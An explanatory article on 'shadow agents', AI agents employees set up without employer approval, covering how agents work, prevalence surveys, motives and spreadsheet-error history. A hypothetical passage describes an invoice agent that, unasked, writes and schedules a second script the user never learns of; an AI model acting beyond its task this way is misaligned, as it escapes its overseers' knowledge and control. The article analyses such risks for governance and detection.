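# AI agents built by employees without their organisation's approval

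## What counts as a shadow agent

A shadow agent is an AI agent that an employee builds, configures or installs for work without the employer's approval or knowledge. An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, repeatedly chooses actions for tools to carry out, such as reading a file, sending an email, running a command or changing a record. The term follows "shadow IT", an older name for technology used at work without the IT department's approval. Unlike most other unapproved software, an agent can act without anyone specifying every step in advance, and an employee who cannot program can now make one by describing it in a few sentences.

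In an invented example, a finance analyst spends part of every Monday copying figures from emailed invoices into a ledger, the record of what the company owes and to whom. She sets up an agent that reads the invoices in her mailbox and updates the ledger. The agent works, and she doesn't tell IT about it.

### The loop

The analyst tells the agent to enter this week's invoices. The agent program sends this instruction to the model with a list of tools, such as one that searches the mailbox, one that opens an attachment and one that adds a line to the ledger. The model only produces text, so it cannot run these tools itself. It writes a request, in a fixed format, to search the mailbox for "invoice" from Monday onwards. Ordinary code reads the request, runs the search and sends the eleven messages it finds back to the model. The model then requests the first attachment, and the code opens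 it and returns the contents. This cycle repeats until the model returns a closing message instead of a request, or the program reaches a limit on the number of steps.

An agent differs from more rigid automation in that the model chooses what to do next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls the rigid kind a "workflow", in which code fixes the path in advance and the model only fills in steps along it. A script that always takes the newest attachment from an analyst's mailbox, has the model extract the invoice total and writes it in the next row of a ledger is a workflow. If the model is given the mailbox and ledger as tools and decides what to do next, the script becomes an agent. If an invoice then arrives in euros, the ledger is in pounds and nobody has written a rule for this, the model might look up the exchange rate, leave the analyst a note, or enter the euro figure as though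 it were pounds. The guide suggests that building an agent takes little engineering, since agents are typically just language models using tools in a loop.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on Windows computers, lists three conditions for an agent. It uses a language model, either over the internet or on the same machine, it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and it has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, the file system or a browser. A commercial coding assistant meets all three conditions, and so does a home-made agent written as a script of a few dozen lines, with no product name or installer.

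### Tools, grants and builders

The analyst's agent needs a connection to the ledger. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common standard for such connections, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through it. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* divides what a server offers into tools (actions, such as adding a ledger line), resources (data, such as a list of suppliers) and prompts (ready-made instructions for a common task). Some servers run on the internet and others on the user's own machine. The MCP project's own tutorial warns that its local file server runs with the user's account permissions and can perform any file operation the user could. The agent therefore inherits the analyst's access, and nobody in IT has to grant it. MCP is now widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026)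 reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's development kits.

The mailbox is a different problem because it sits behind a login at an email provider. The crude solution is to give the agent the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for avoiding this, lists the problems with sharing a password: the outside program has to store it, the program gets overly broad access to the account, and the owner cannot cut off one such program without changing the password and cutting off all of them. In the standard's example of the alternative, a printing service needs a user's photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in directly to a server that the photo site trusts, so the printing service never sees her password, and gives her approval. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a particular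 scope (what the service may do) and lifetime.

To give the invoice agent access, the analyst clicks "connect", logs in on the email provider's page and agrees that the app may read her mail. The provider can also issue a refresh token, which the app uses to get new access tokens after the old ones expire, so the agent may still be able to read her mail months after she has forgotten about it. In everyday security usage, "OAuth grant" means this standing permission. In the OAuth standard, "authorization grant" has a narrower meaning, the credential that the app exchanges for its access token.

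Only some agents use a person's access. In announcing the general release of Agent 365, a product for managing agents, Microsoft (2026) distinguishes agents that work on a user's behalf, such as one that organises an employee's inbox, from agents that have their own credentials, such as one that triages support tickets. The analyst's agent is the first kind. Most agents employees make for themselves probably are too, because an employee can lend an agent her own access far more easily than she can open a new account for it in the company's systems.

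The analyst doesn't need to write code either. Google's *Now available* (2025) introduced Workspace Studio, where an employee describes a task in plain language and Google's Gemini model creates an agent that can draw on Gmail, Drive and Sheets. If the ledger is a Google spreadsheet, she could have her agent running within a morning. Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot works in much the same way. According to Microsoft's documentation, if a user asks for a summary of daily emails and their attachments, the builder automatically adds the user's mail as a source.

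The label "agent" is weak evidence that a tool is one, though. One of Google's examples is just a timer that reminds the user every Friday to update a tracker. Much of what people make in these builders will be workflows, or chatbots with some documents attached.

### Three tests

Software is a shadow agent if it acts, an employee set it up for work, and the organisation did not approve it.

An agent that only reads company data still counts as acting, because it selects which data to fetch and pass to a model. This is true of an agent that searches a mailbox and reports what it finds. If an analyst instead pastes an invoice into a chatbot and types the answer into the ledger herself, she is the one acting, so the chatbot is not an agent. Chat products now accept connections to outside services, so the same chatbot can become an agent once she links her mailbox to it.

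"Setting up" an agent means building, configuring or installing it. The analyst meets this test whether she wrote a script, filled in a form or downloaded a finished product.

Approval is the difficult criterion because it leaves no mark on the software. Canale and Soulis note, in discussing detection, that whether a tool is authorised depends on what it is and what the policy says, so it can't be determined from the tool's behaviour. This applies to definition too, since two companies can run the same invoice agent and only one of them has a shadow agent. A shadow agent need not be secret. The finance director may have watched the agent fill in the ledger and told the employee to carry on. The definition of shadow IT that Canale and Soulis take from the researchers Silic and Back depends on formal approval by the IT department, so the director's consent would not count. It might be enough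 in a company where department heads may choose their own software.

Some employers have given permission that is too vague to apply. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with senior staff at 27 Australian operators of energy, water and communications networks. One interviewee described a policy of "freedom within boundaries" that let units experiment at their own discretion. Others said staff took executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to try things. The third test has no clear answer where there is no rule, or only enthusiasm from executives.

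### Neighbouring terms

Shadow AI is any unapproved use of AI at work, such as pasting an invoice into a chatbot. Every shadow agent is a case of shadow AI, but shadow AI need not involve an agent. Shadow IT is broader still and also includes unapproved laptops, file-sharing accounts and spreadsheets.

Much of the literature that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues review treats shadow AI as an extension of shadow IT, while several studies hold that it is different because it happens in prompts and leaves no installed system to list. The second argument is good for chatbots but weaker for agents, which leave a script, a configuration file or an OAuth grant. In this respect, the analyst's agent is more like an unapproved database than a chatbot.

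A shadow agent is one that the organisation has not approved, however well it works. It may do its job perfectly for years. If the company had reviewed the invoice agent and given it access to the ledger, and the agent had then entered euros as pounds, the agent would be faulty but not a shadow agent, and the company would have reason to reconsider its review.

The analyst is not a malicious insider either. *Shadow IT*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says shadow IT is rarely malicious and normally comes from staff who struggle to finish a task with the tools they have. If an employee builds an agent to copy the supplier list for a competitor, it fails the second test because he did not set it up for work. IBM's explainer on shadow IT also excludes malware planted by hackers, limiting the term to what authorised users deploy. An employee who hides an agent is not necessarily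 malicious. Canale and Soulis include among their actors an "evader" who renames programs or runs an agent inside a virtual machine to conceal it. The agent still counts as a shadow agent, even though the evader may only want to finish work on time.

### Hard cases

Suppose the company has left Workspace Studio on for everyone, and the analyst builds her agent there but never enters it in the company's registry, which lists each agent with its owner and permissions. The company has approved the platform, so the agent's status depends on the policy for using it. If staff may build whatever they like there, her agent is approved but unlisted. If they may build only on condition that they register their agents, hers is a shadow agent. NHIMG's *Shadow Agent*, a trade glossary entry, is stricter and counts any agent deployed without formal registration, identity governance or security oversight.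 An agent can easily go unregistered. In Microsoft's *Build your first agent with Agent Builder*, the maker publishes an agent by selecting "Create" and may keep it private. The registry that Microsoft (2025) announced covered agents with a Microsoft identity and agents that administrators chose to register, with shadow agents to be added "soon".

Suppose the company approves the agent for supplier invoices, and the analyst points it at the payroll mailbox, which she is also entitled to read. The company has approved the tool and her access, but not using them together. An interviewee in the Australian study described this pattern as a driver of shadow AI, and another gave the example of an analysis that revealed what a colleague earned without breaking any access control. It makes sense to approve an agent together with its data and purpose, so an agent used outside those limits is a shadow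 agent for the new use. That only works if somebody stated the limits. An approval that reads "the invoice agent is fine" doesn't settle whether the agent may be used on payroll data.

A feature that a vendor switches on fails the second test, since no employee set it up. Interviewees in the same study complained that suppliers turned on AI features in products their organisations already used, sometimes mentioning the AI in small print. This is a gap in oversight between the customer and the supplier. A shadow agent appears only when an employee uses the feature to make one, which can happen soon after the feature arrives. Workspace Studio was on or off by default depending on each organisation's release preference. In organisations on Google's rapid schedule, administrators saw the settings at the same time as their users got the product. Administrators on the slower schedule had about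 a month between the two.

Personal assistants make it unclear what "for work" means. In a set of forecasts from Google Cloud's security advisers, published in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (deSouza, 2025), Anton Chuvakin singles out employees who connect their personal agents to corporate systems. If the analyst links the assistant on her own phone to her work mailbox so that it can handle invoices, linking it counts as setting it up for work, and it is a shadow agent. If she links it so that it can see when she is free for dinner, her purpose is private, yet the assistant may have the same permission to read her mail. A literal reading of the second test excludes this agent, which is a poor result for an employer who cares about access. It seems better to count connecting an agent to a work account as setting it up for work, whatever the purpose, but that stretches the ordinary meaning of the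 words.

The last case, in which an agent creates another program unasked, has no good answer. The analyst's agent finds that three suppliers never attach their invoices, so it writes a second script that runs each night, calls a model and emails reminders. She did not ask for the script and doesn't know it exists. Canale and Soulis call the things an agent leaves behind second-order shadow IT, and the things those make in turn third-order. They treat all of it as unapproved technology, so who set it up hardly matters to them, but it does matter under the three tests. Attributing the script to the analyst seems fair, since she started the chain and the script is only one step away. It seems less fair after four steps, or if the first agent was approved and no employee did anything wrong. Products that build other software on request are already on sale or in preview. Microsoft (2025) described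 two Copilot agents that make apps and workflows for employees, though in that case the employee asks for them. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how often agents' creations produce further ones without human involvement.

### How sources use the words

Jorge Blanco, another of the advisers in deSouza's collection, uses "shadow agent" in much the same sense as the three tests, for agents that employees deploy without corporate approval. Microsoft uses the term for unmanaged agents on laptops and in the cloud, which it describes as part of a "new wave of shadow AI". The two categories overlap heavily, but an agent that the finance director formally approved is still unmanaged if it runs on a laptop that no IT system monitors. Cloud Security Alliance's *Shadow AI Agents* calls shadow agents an insider threat, but also says that trusted employees trying to work faster often create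 them. "Insider" here means that the access is inside the organisation, not that anyone intends harm.

The most important distinction for interpreting the evidence is between agents and chatbots. IBM's *What is shadow AI?* illustrates the term with an employee who has a language model write a report. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports a September 2026 warning in which the NCSC cited Microsoft research that 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved, including chatbots. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026) gives a figure of 29% of employees for unapproved agents, though some respondents may have had a chatbot in mind. In the Australian interviews, 26 of the 27 organisations reported shadow AI, but none reported a shadow agent.

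## How common shadow agents are and why employees build them

No one has yet counted shadow agents in a known population of employees. Canale and Soulis, who published a detector for them in November 2026, leave that count to future work. Most available figures cover either unapproved chatbot use or all agents, approved or not, so they don't show how many unapproved agents there are.

Suppose the finance analyst's company has 1,000 employees, and 400 of them paste work into chatbots that IT has not approved. Staff also run 60 agents, five of them without IT's approval. Only those five are shadow agents, but a survey about unapproved AI would show that 40% of employees use it, and a vendor looking for agents would list the company as one that uses them.

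### Unapproved chatbot use

The best evidence on chatbots is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only those with jobs answered the workplace questions, more than 32,000 people according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. KPMG sells advice on trustworthy AI.

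Of these workers, 58% said they used AI at work at least every few months. Of those who did, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided; some used both. Employers may approve of some free tools, so the more useful figure is the 44% who admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, including 13% who said they did so only rarely. The researchers suspect that people under-reported this behaviour even though the survey was anonymous.

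None of these figures measures agent use. The closest answer option, chosen by 18% of AI users, covered specialised tools such as predictive analytics and workflow automation, and it didn't separate approved from unapproved tools. The survey also ended only about two months after Anthropic released MCP. More recent figures have the same limitation. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools, but those tools are chatbots.

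### Agents of any kind

In February 2026, Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reported that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies were using active agents. The figure comes from usage data sent back by Microsoft's own products. It covers agents that were in use during the last 28 days of November 2025 and were built with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, two Microsoft tools that require little or no programming.

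Microsoft set a low threshold for "active". An agent qualified if it was in production and had either interacted with a user or run by itself at least once during those 28 days. A company of 100,000 people would count among the 80% if one employee asked one agent one question. Some of these agents may also be chatbots with documents attached. But the telemetry doesn't cover agents built with other companies' tools, including home-made scripts.

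The figure doesn't separate approved agents from unapproved ones. Microsoft says only that IT departments have approved some of the agents and not others. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject, since the same publication promotes Agent 365, its product for managing agents.

Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (June 2026) reported that 50.8% of the developers whose machines Snyk scanned had at least one MCP server installed, and about 43% ran two or more AI coding tools. Snyk sells software for finding and controlling such servers and tools, and its data included early adopters of that software.

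An installed MCP server is good but indirect evidence that someone is using an agent, but poor evidence that the agent is unapproved. Snyk says that developers often install these servers outside central review, but gives no figure. Many employers have adopted MCP themselves. Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026) surveyed 100 senior technical leaders in the software industry and found that nearly half of software companies were using it in production, though Stacklok sells an MCP platform. Employers may therefore have approved many of the servers on Snyk's list.

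Researchers have also found that agents are common in programming. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% used coding agents. Many of those projects weren't done for an employer, so they didn't need an employer's approval to use agents.

Snyk also examined more than 3,000 corporate accounts and found agentic systems in 33%, according to Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026). Based on the same research, Snyk (2026) says that most security programmes see only about a third of their organisation's AI footprint. It counted models together with the parts around them, such as agent frameworks, MCP servers and datasets, and got a total about three times the number of models. The claim assumes that a security team lists only its models. Because Snyk's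 total includes approved parts, the claim doesn't show that organisations fail to find most of their unapproved tools, although Canale and Soulis cite it as evidence of this.

### Unapproved agents

Microsoft's other widely quoted number, that 29% of employees have used unapproved agents for work, is the only one that appears to measure shadow agents directly. But it comes from a survey of data security leaders, not of employees in general. Hypothesis Group, a research firm that Microsoft hired, surveyed 1,725 chief information security officers and people in similar posts in ten countries from 16 July to 11 August 2025. All worked at organisations with at least 500 staff, and the sample excluded education, government and non-profits.

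*Cyber Pulse* cites Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), the published results of that survey, for the 29% figure. That report includes neither the figure nor the question behind it. Its closest result is that 38% of the security leaders worried about employees using agents without proper approval or human oversight.

Without the wording of the survey question, the 29% could mean at least three things: the leaders' average guess at the share of their staff who use such agents, the share of leaders who knew of any case, or the share who had used one themselves. The first seems most likely, because security leaders also supplied the survey's percentages of employees who use personal accounts and devices for AI. Even then, the figure would be a guess about other people's behaviour, some of which those people were hiding. Microsoft's own publicity did not distinguish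 leaders' answers from employees' use. One announcement said that 29% of employees "report using" unsanctioned agents, and the headline of another said that nearly one in three employees use them.

*Unmanaged AI poses new ‘shadow agent’ crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a newer survey by Veeam, which sells data protection. In the survey, 67% of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa said employees were creating autonomous AI workflows that IT could not fully track. In Germany the figure was 79%. These figures are more relevant here than a survey of chatbots, but they are percentages of organisations, and an organisation with only one such employee would be included. They may also include approved agents, because an IT department could approve the analyst's invoice agent and still have no record of what it did last Monday.

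*Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports telemetry from Reco, which sells security for AI agents. Reco found that 80% of AI tools ran without IT oversight, and estimated that smaller firms had 414 unsanctioned tools for every 1,000 employees. These are AI tools of all kinds, though Reco's chief executive moved directly from the figure to the dangers of agents. The estimate also doesn't show how many employees have unsanctioned tools, since one person may have several.

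Some surveys measure only concern about shadow AI and don't show how common shadow agents are. For example, *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats* (Ward, 2026) cites a finding by the software company Nutanix that 87% of executives believe shadow AI creates business risk.

### The Australian interviews

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran a much smaller study than these surveys, but they asked about agents and have no discovery product to sell. Between December 2025 and April 2026 they interviewed 32 executives, managers and specialists at ten water and sewerage operators, ten energy operators and seven communications operators. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered what the organisation knew or suspected about informal AI use, what risks it saw and what it did about them.

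Only one organisation reported no shadow AI, and it had blocked unapproved tools early in ChatGPT's rise. Elsewhere, one interviewee estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it. Users included administrators with elevated permissions and at least one interviewee, who had used it to prepare a technical report. Staff mainly used chatbots to draft documents, research regulations and get help with code. Some uploaded engineering drawings or regulatory submissions. At one organisation, software that monitors for sensitive data leaving the company recorded more than 1,300 events in a month. No interviewee described catastrophic harm.

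No interviewee reported a shadow agent. One described employees' AI use as "just chat", and another named agent-building platforms and said the organisation was seeing none of them. The closest examples were a handful of home-made systems that find passages in company documents and give them to a model to answer questions. These are workflows rather than agents because they follow a fixed path. The interviewee who described them said IT learned of them only when their makers wanted to share them.

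Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues conclude that shadow AI causes "assurance erosion". An operator of a power network has to be able to show a regulator which systems it runs, what data they handle and who is responsible for a decision, and staff who use shadow AI weaken its ability to do this.

The simplest form is boundary bypass, such as when an employee pastes a spreadsheet into a public chatbot. The data goes to a service that the organisation doesn't monitor and has no records from. The organisation may know that staff use the service but not what they use it for.

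Capability expansion happens inside approved software, when vendors add features or employees use it in ways that were not reviewed. The original approval then no longer matches what the product does, and the logs may contain nothing unusual.

The remaining route is governance circumvention, in which a technically skilled employee runs a model or builds a system on her own and connects it to company data, with no prior review and no audit trail. The home-made document systems were built this way.

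The analysis excludes autonomous agents in production or control systems, so it describes what chatbots and small private projects already do to an operator's records. An agent built by an employee would probably also enter the organisation through governance circumvention. The operator would then be unable to reconstruct the agent's actions, such as changes to a ledger, as well.

### Is there a boom?

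Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no shadow agents at the 27 operators, but they recruited through professional networks, not at random, and they acknowledge that senior staff may miss what happens on the front line. With a random sample and leaders who could see every agent, the same result would have made it unlikely that more than about one operator in ten had any. The document systems stayed hidden until their makers wanted to share them, and a builder with no wish to share could have stayed hidden for longer. The monitoring that interviewees described looks for visits to public AI services and for uploads, so it probably catches a chatbot more easily than a short script. Some operators had also switched off agent features in approved products, and all of them work under heavy regulation.

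The interviews are still hard to reconcile with the idea that shadow agents are already almost everywhere and managers know it. If 67% of such operators had leaders who knew of agents they couldn't track, as in Veeam's survey, the chance of finding 27 in a row who reported none would be less than one in a trillion. The difference has to come from who answered, when they answered, or how they understood the question. Wording is a likely cause, because Veeam's phrase also covers approved agents with poor logs.

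The number of AI agents can grow rapidly without a similar rise in shadow agents. Snyk says the share of organisations running the most complete kind of agentic system nearly doubled between its January and August 2026 reports, but that growth could be largely projects that IT departments approved and paid for. Canale and Soulis argue that unapproved tools could multiply exponentially once agents start building other agents. However, they chose the numbers in their model for illustration and say they don't know whether any organisation has reached that point.

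### Why employees do it

Almost all the evidence on motives comes from chatbot use. In the Australian study, the evidence is also second-hand, because it comes from leaders explaining why their staff do it.

Interviewees repeatedly mentioned slow approval. One said that an organisation with five-year planning cycles can't take advantage of a new technology, and another described four-year regulatory cycles in which an operator that fails to foresee a cost misses its chance to fund it. Public chatbots also cost the company nothing, unlike approved tools. Some managers accepted the use of unapproved tools for the time being. One planned to end employees' personal subscriptions once Microsoft's Copilot arrived, and another expected to block public tools only after providing an official one.

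Official tools don't always meet employees' needs, even once they are available. One operator still had databases from the 1980s, and another interviewee said that people looked for their own solutions when approved tools couldn't handle the available data. Staff at several operators kept using public chatbots after getting Copilot, partly out of habit, since many had started using ChatGPT before there was a policy.

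Executives encourage this, sometimes without meaning to. The Australian staff who took their leaders' enthusiasm as permission may have been right. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) reports that top executives are nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to prefer speed to AI security controls. Pressure also comes from employees themselves. In the Melbourne survey, 48% worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI at work.

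Rules on AI use are often unclear or absent. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 34% of employees said their organisation had a policy guiding the use of generative AI, 6% said generative AI was banned, 41% said there was neither a policy nor a ban, and 19% didn't know. Of those who used AI, 56% had done so without knowing whether it was allowed.

Some employees break rules even when they are clear. Inappropriate use, such as breaking policies or uploading company data, was most common among employees who reported a ban (67%), compared with 56% where a policy guided use and 33% where there was no policy. The researchers suggest that bans may be ineffective. They may be right, but this comparison can't establish it, because a ban turns previously allowed behaviour into a breach, and employers with the most uncontrolled use may be the most likely to impose one. The Australian operator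 that blocked tools early reported no shadow AI, although interviewees elsewhere warned that bans push people onto personal devices, where the company can't see what they do.

These motives should apply to agents too, some of them more strongly. The analyst can paste an invoice into a chatbot in a minute, while an agent might take her a morning to set up, but it then saves her part of every Monday. Getting the agent approved would probably take longer than getting a chatbot approved, because someone would have to consider its access to the mailbox and the ledger. She has another reason to build one if her old systems don't connect to each other, because she wants to hand over the work of moving figures between them. But only about half of the employees in the Melbourne survey thought they could use AI effectively, and people without that confidence seem unlikely to build agents even when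 the tools are easy to use. Employees who build agents are therefore likely to be much less common than those who break the rules with a chatbot.

### What a sound measurement would need

Unapproved chatbot use is common, and agents of some kind are present in most of the largest American companies and on many programmers' machines. Shadow agents almost certainly exist in some of those companies, but the published figures don't show what share of employees have one. It could be below 1% or well above 10%.

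A good study would start with a random sample of employees from many organisations and all kinds of jobs, rather than a security vendor's customers. It would apply one definition of an agent, so that a reminder timer isn't counted just because its maker called it an agent. The researchers would have to check laptops for programs and scripts, email and cloud accounts for OAuth grants, and agent builders such as Copilot Studio, because an agent in one of these places may leave no trace in the others.

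They would also have to scan more than once. In laboratory tests by Canale and Soulis, a single scan had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an agent that ran only occasionally. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance, eight scans would find such an agent 96% of the time. Canale and Soulis propose a field study that would run their detector without the notice it normally shows to users. This would keep people from changing their behaviour, but it raises a question about consent. An anonymous survey of the same employees could then give some idea of what the scans missed, particularly on personal phones and computers.

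The last requirement for counting shadow agents is a record of what each employer approved, for which data and for what purpose. Many employers may not have one. Without it, even a perfect scan could count only the total number of agents, not how many were shadow agents.

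## What went wrong with spreadsheets and shadow IT

Employees were building their own software, mostly in spreadsheets, long before they could build agents. Researchers call this end-user computing, in which people who are not professional programmers make their own applications. They have run experiments and audits since the 1980s on how often such work goes wrong, so it is far better studied than shadow agents. Spreadsheets only partly overlap with shadow IT, though. An employer can approve a spreadsheet, rely on it for years and still get wrong numbers from it.

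### How often spreadsheets are wrong

The usual measure of spreadsheet errors is the cell error rate, the percentage of cells that contain an error. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawai'i has collected these figures for decades. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average rate of 3.9% across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets working alone.

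People make mistakes at about this rate in other work too. In four large collections of software inspections at companies, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines of code had errors. Panko puts the normal range at 1% to 5% for any simple but non-trivial mental task, such as writing or calculating. Experience helps less than most people expect. Novices make at most about twice as many errors as people with more than six months' practice, and the rate hardly falls after those six months.

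Most spreadsheet errors are mistakes of logic or omissions. In one experiment, 45% were errors of logic, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical, such as typing a wrong figure or pointing to the wrong cell. In another task, people had to estimate the cost of building a wall and were told that crews of two would work three eight-hour days. Almost everyone who left something out left out one of those three numbers.

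A rate of 3.9% sounds tolerable until the formulas depend on each other. If each formula has a probability *e* of being wrong, it has a probability 1 − *e* of being right. The probability that *n* formulas are all right is then (1 − *e*)^*n*, and the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. For a budget in which 100 different formulas feed one total, with *e* = 0.039, this gives 1 − 0.961^100, or about 98%. The result for other sizes and error rates is:

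| Cell error rate | 10 formulas | 25 formulas | 100 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 33% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 99% |

The calculation assumes that a mistake in one formula doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, but real errors cluster. Someone who misunderstands a tax rule will get it wrong in every formula that involves the tax, and copying a bad formula down a column repeats the mistake in each row. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which each error covered about ten cells on average. If the budget's 100 formulas were really ten blocks of ten, with each block either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance of an error would be 33% instead of 98%.

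Researchers partly correct for copied formulas. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) applies the calculation only to unique formulas, and Panko and Halverson count an error once, where it first occurs, however often it is copied. Large spreadsheets still have many unique formulas. Panko cites an analysis of 9,120 spreadsheets from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They averaged more than 2,200 formula cells each. Even if only one in twenty of those cells held a unique formula, the files would average over 100 unique formulas each.

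Audits of spreadsheets in real use are consistent with the arithmetic. Panko combines six sets of inspections in which inspectors spent several days on each file and found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), one of his earlier reviews, reports errors in only 24% of 367 audited spreadsheets. But most of the older audits in that review used methods that would miss the majority of errors, and the most recent ones found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets.

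The 94% doesn't describe every spreadsheet in an office, because commercial auditing firms carried out most of the inspections, and their clients probably chose files that mattered or already worried them. *Correctness is not enough* warns of biased samples and notes that auditors disagree about what counts as a significant error. It also reports cell error rates from 0.38% to 2.5% in field audits and from 1.1% to 21% in laboratories. Even at 0.38%, a spreadsheet with 1,000 unique formulas has a 98% chance of containing at least one error, if the errors are independent.

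### Why checking misses so much

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet. In one of these experiments, researchers planted 14 errors in a spreadsheet and gave it to experienced developers. Fewer than 60% of the developers caught even the simplest error, fewer than 10% caught the three hardest, and nobody found all 14.

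In the 100-formula budget, a 3.9% error rate means about four errors. A check that catches 60% of them leaves between one and two, and the chance that the budget still contains an error falls only from 98% to 79%. A second check would help less than the first, because the remaining errors are likely to be harder to find. Software companies have teams of three to five or more people inspect code, because a lone inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors.

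Panko argues that so few companies test spreadsheets this thoroughly because people notice the errors they fix but cannot see the ones they miss, so every correction feels like proof that they were careful. He says that every study of the question has found developers overconfident, and he concludes that nobody should trust a method for reducing errors until someone has tested it rigorously.

### How much the errors matter

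A spreadsheet error may not affect any result that people use. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) examined 117 errors and separately counted those that changed a result.

Estimates of how many spreadsheets contain serious errors differ widely. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets and American accounting law, reports that Panko interviewed two heads of spreadsheet auditing practices, who independently gave figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain "show stopper" errors. The accounting firm KPMG audited 22 spreadsheets, counting only errors that would make a difference to decision makers, and found such errors in 91% of them.

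Both figures could be right, because an error can be large enough to matter to a decision without ruining a deal. The 5% figure is weaker because it comes from two people's experience. Panko cites a count of 65,806 spreadsheets on the departmental servers of two organisations, and 5% of those would be about 3,300. The true number is probably lower, because people don't hire auditors to check trivial spreadsheets.

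### The London Whale

In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Bruno Iksil had built the positions, and other traders called him the London Whale. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on them.

The office had a limit on its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most it should lose on all but a few unusually bad days. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a teaching case on the bank's risk models, the office broke the limit on four consecutive days in January. On 30 January it switched to a new VaR model, and the measured risk immediately fell by about half.

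The new model ran on a chain of Excel spreadsheets. In a report quoted by the New Statesman, the bank's own task force found that staff had to complete them by hand, "copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another". ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) quotes the view of the bank's Model Review Group that the manual process was "error prone" and "not easily scalable". A risk committee approved the model anyway, according to the finance magazine CFO, and nobody automated the process.

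One formula was meant to measure the change in a rate as a fraction of its average level. It subtracted the old rate from the new one, but then divided by the sum of the two rates instead of their average. Because the sum is twice the average, the formula halved every change. If a rate rose from 4% to 5%, for example, the relative change would be 1 ÷ 4.5, or 22%, but the spreadsheet would divide by 9 and get 11%.

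R-bloggers' *Did an Excel error bring down the London Whale?* quotes the task force as writing that this error probably muted volatility by a factor of two and lowered the VaR. The task force couldn't establish exactly how much it lowered the VaR. According to the podcast Dear Analyst, which reads from the report's appendix, the error was discovered only after the bank had decided to abandon the model.

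GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* gives the office's VaR for the first quarter as $67 million under the new method and $129 million under the old one. The new model also differed from the old one by design, so the formula should not be blamed for the whole gap, even though the ratio is close to two. The bank did not mention the change when it filed its first-quarter numbers in April, and investors learned of it only in May.

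The faulty spreadsheet was only part of the cause of what Dear Analyst calls a "$6.2B Excel error". It understated one measure of risk and helped to make a breached limit look safe, but it didn't determine the trades, and much of the position existed before the model changed. Iksil, his colleagues and their managers disregarded several other risk measures and limits in the same quarter, according to the teaching case. CFO reports that the risk committee met infrequently, and that some of the office's risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge it. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built the position. Better supervision would probably have stopped the trading whatever the spreadsheet showed, and correcting the spreadsheet alone might have changed very little.

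However, the task force had its own reasons to assign blame, and its leader, Michael Cavanagh, was a senior executive of the bank. In Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review inside job* (2013), Harvey Pitt, a former head of the US securities regulator, called that choice of leader potentially "foolish in the extreme". Fortune noted that much of the blame fell on executives who had already left and on junior staff, including an overworked employee who had pasted the wrong figures into a spreadsheet. The formula error is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute, but a bank's review of itself deserves less trust on how much that error mattered compared with senior managers' decisions.

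### The missing COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020 Public Health England, then the national public health agency, loaded positive COVID-19 test results from laboratories into Excel templates, which fed the official daily count. The templates used an older file format that holds 65,536 rows, while the newer format holds more than a million. As infections rose, some files ran out of rows, and the cases that didn't fit never reached the next system.

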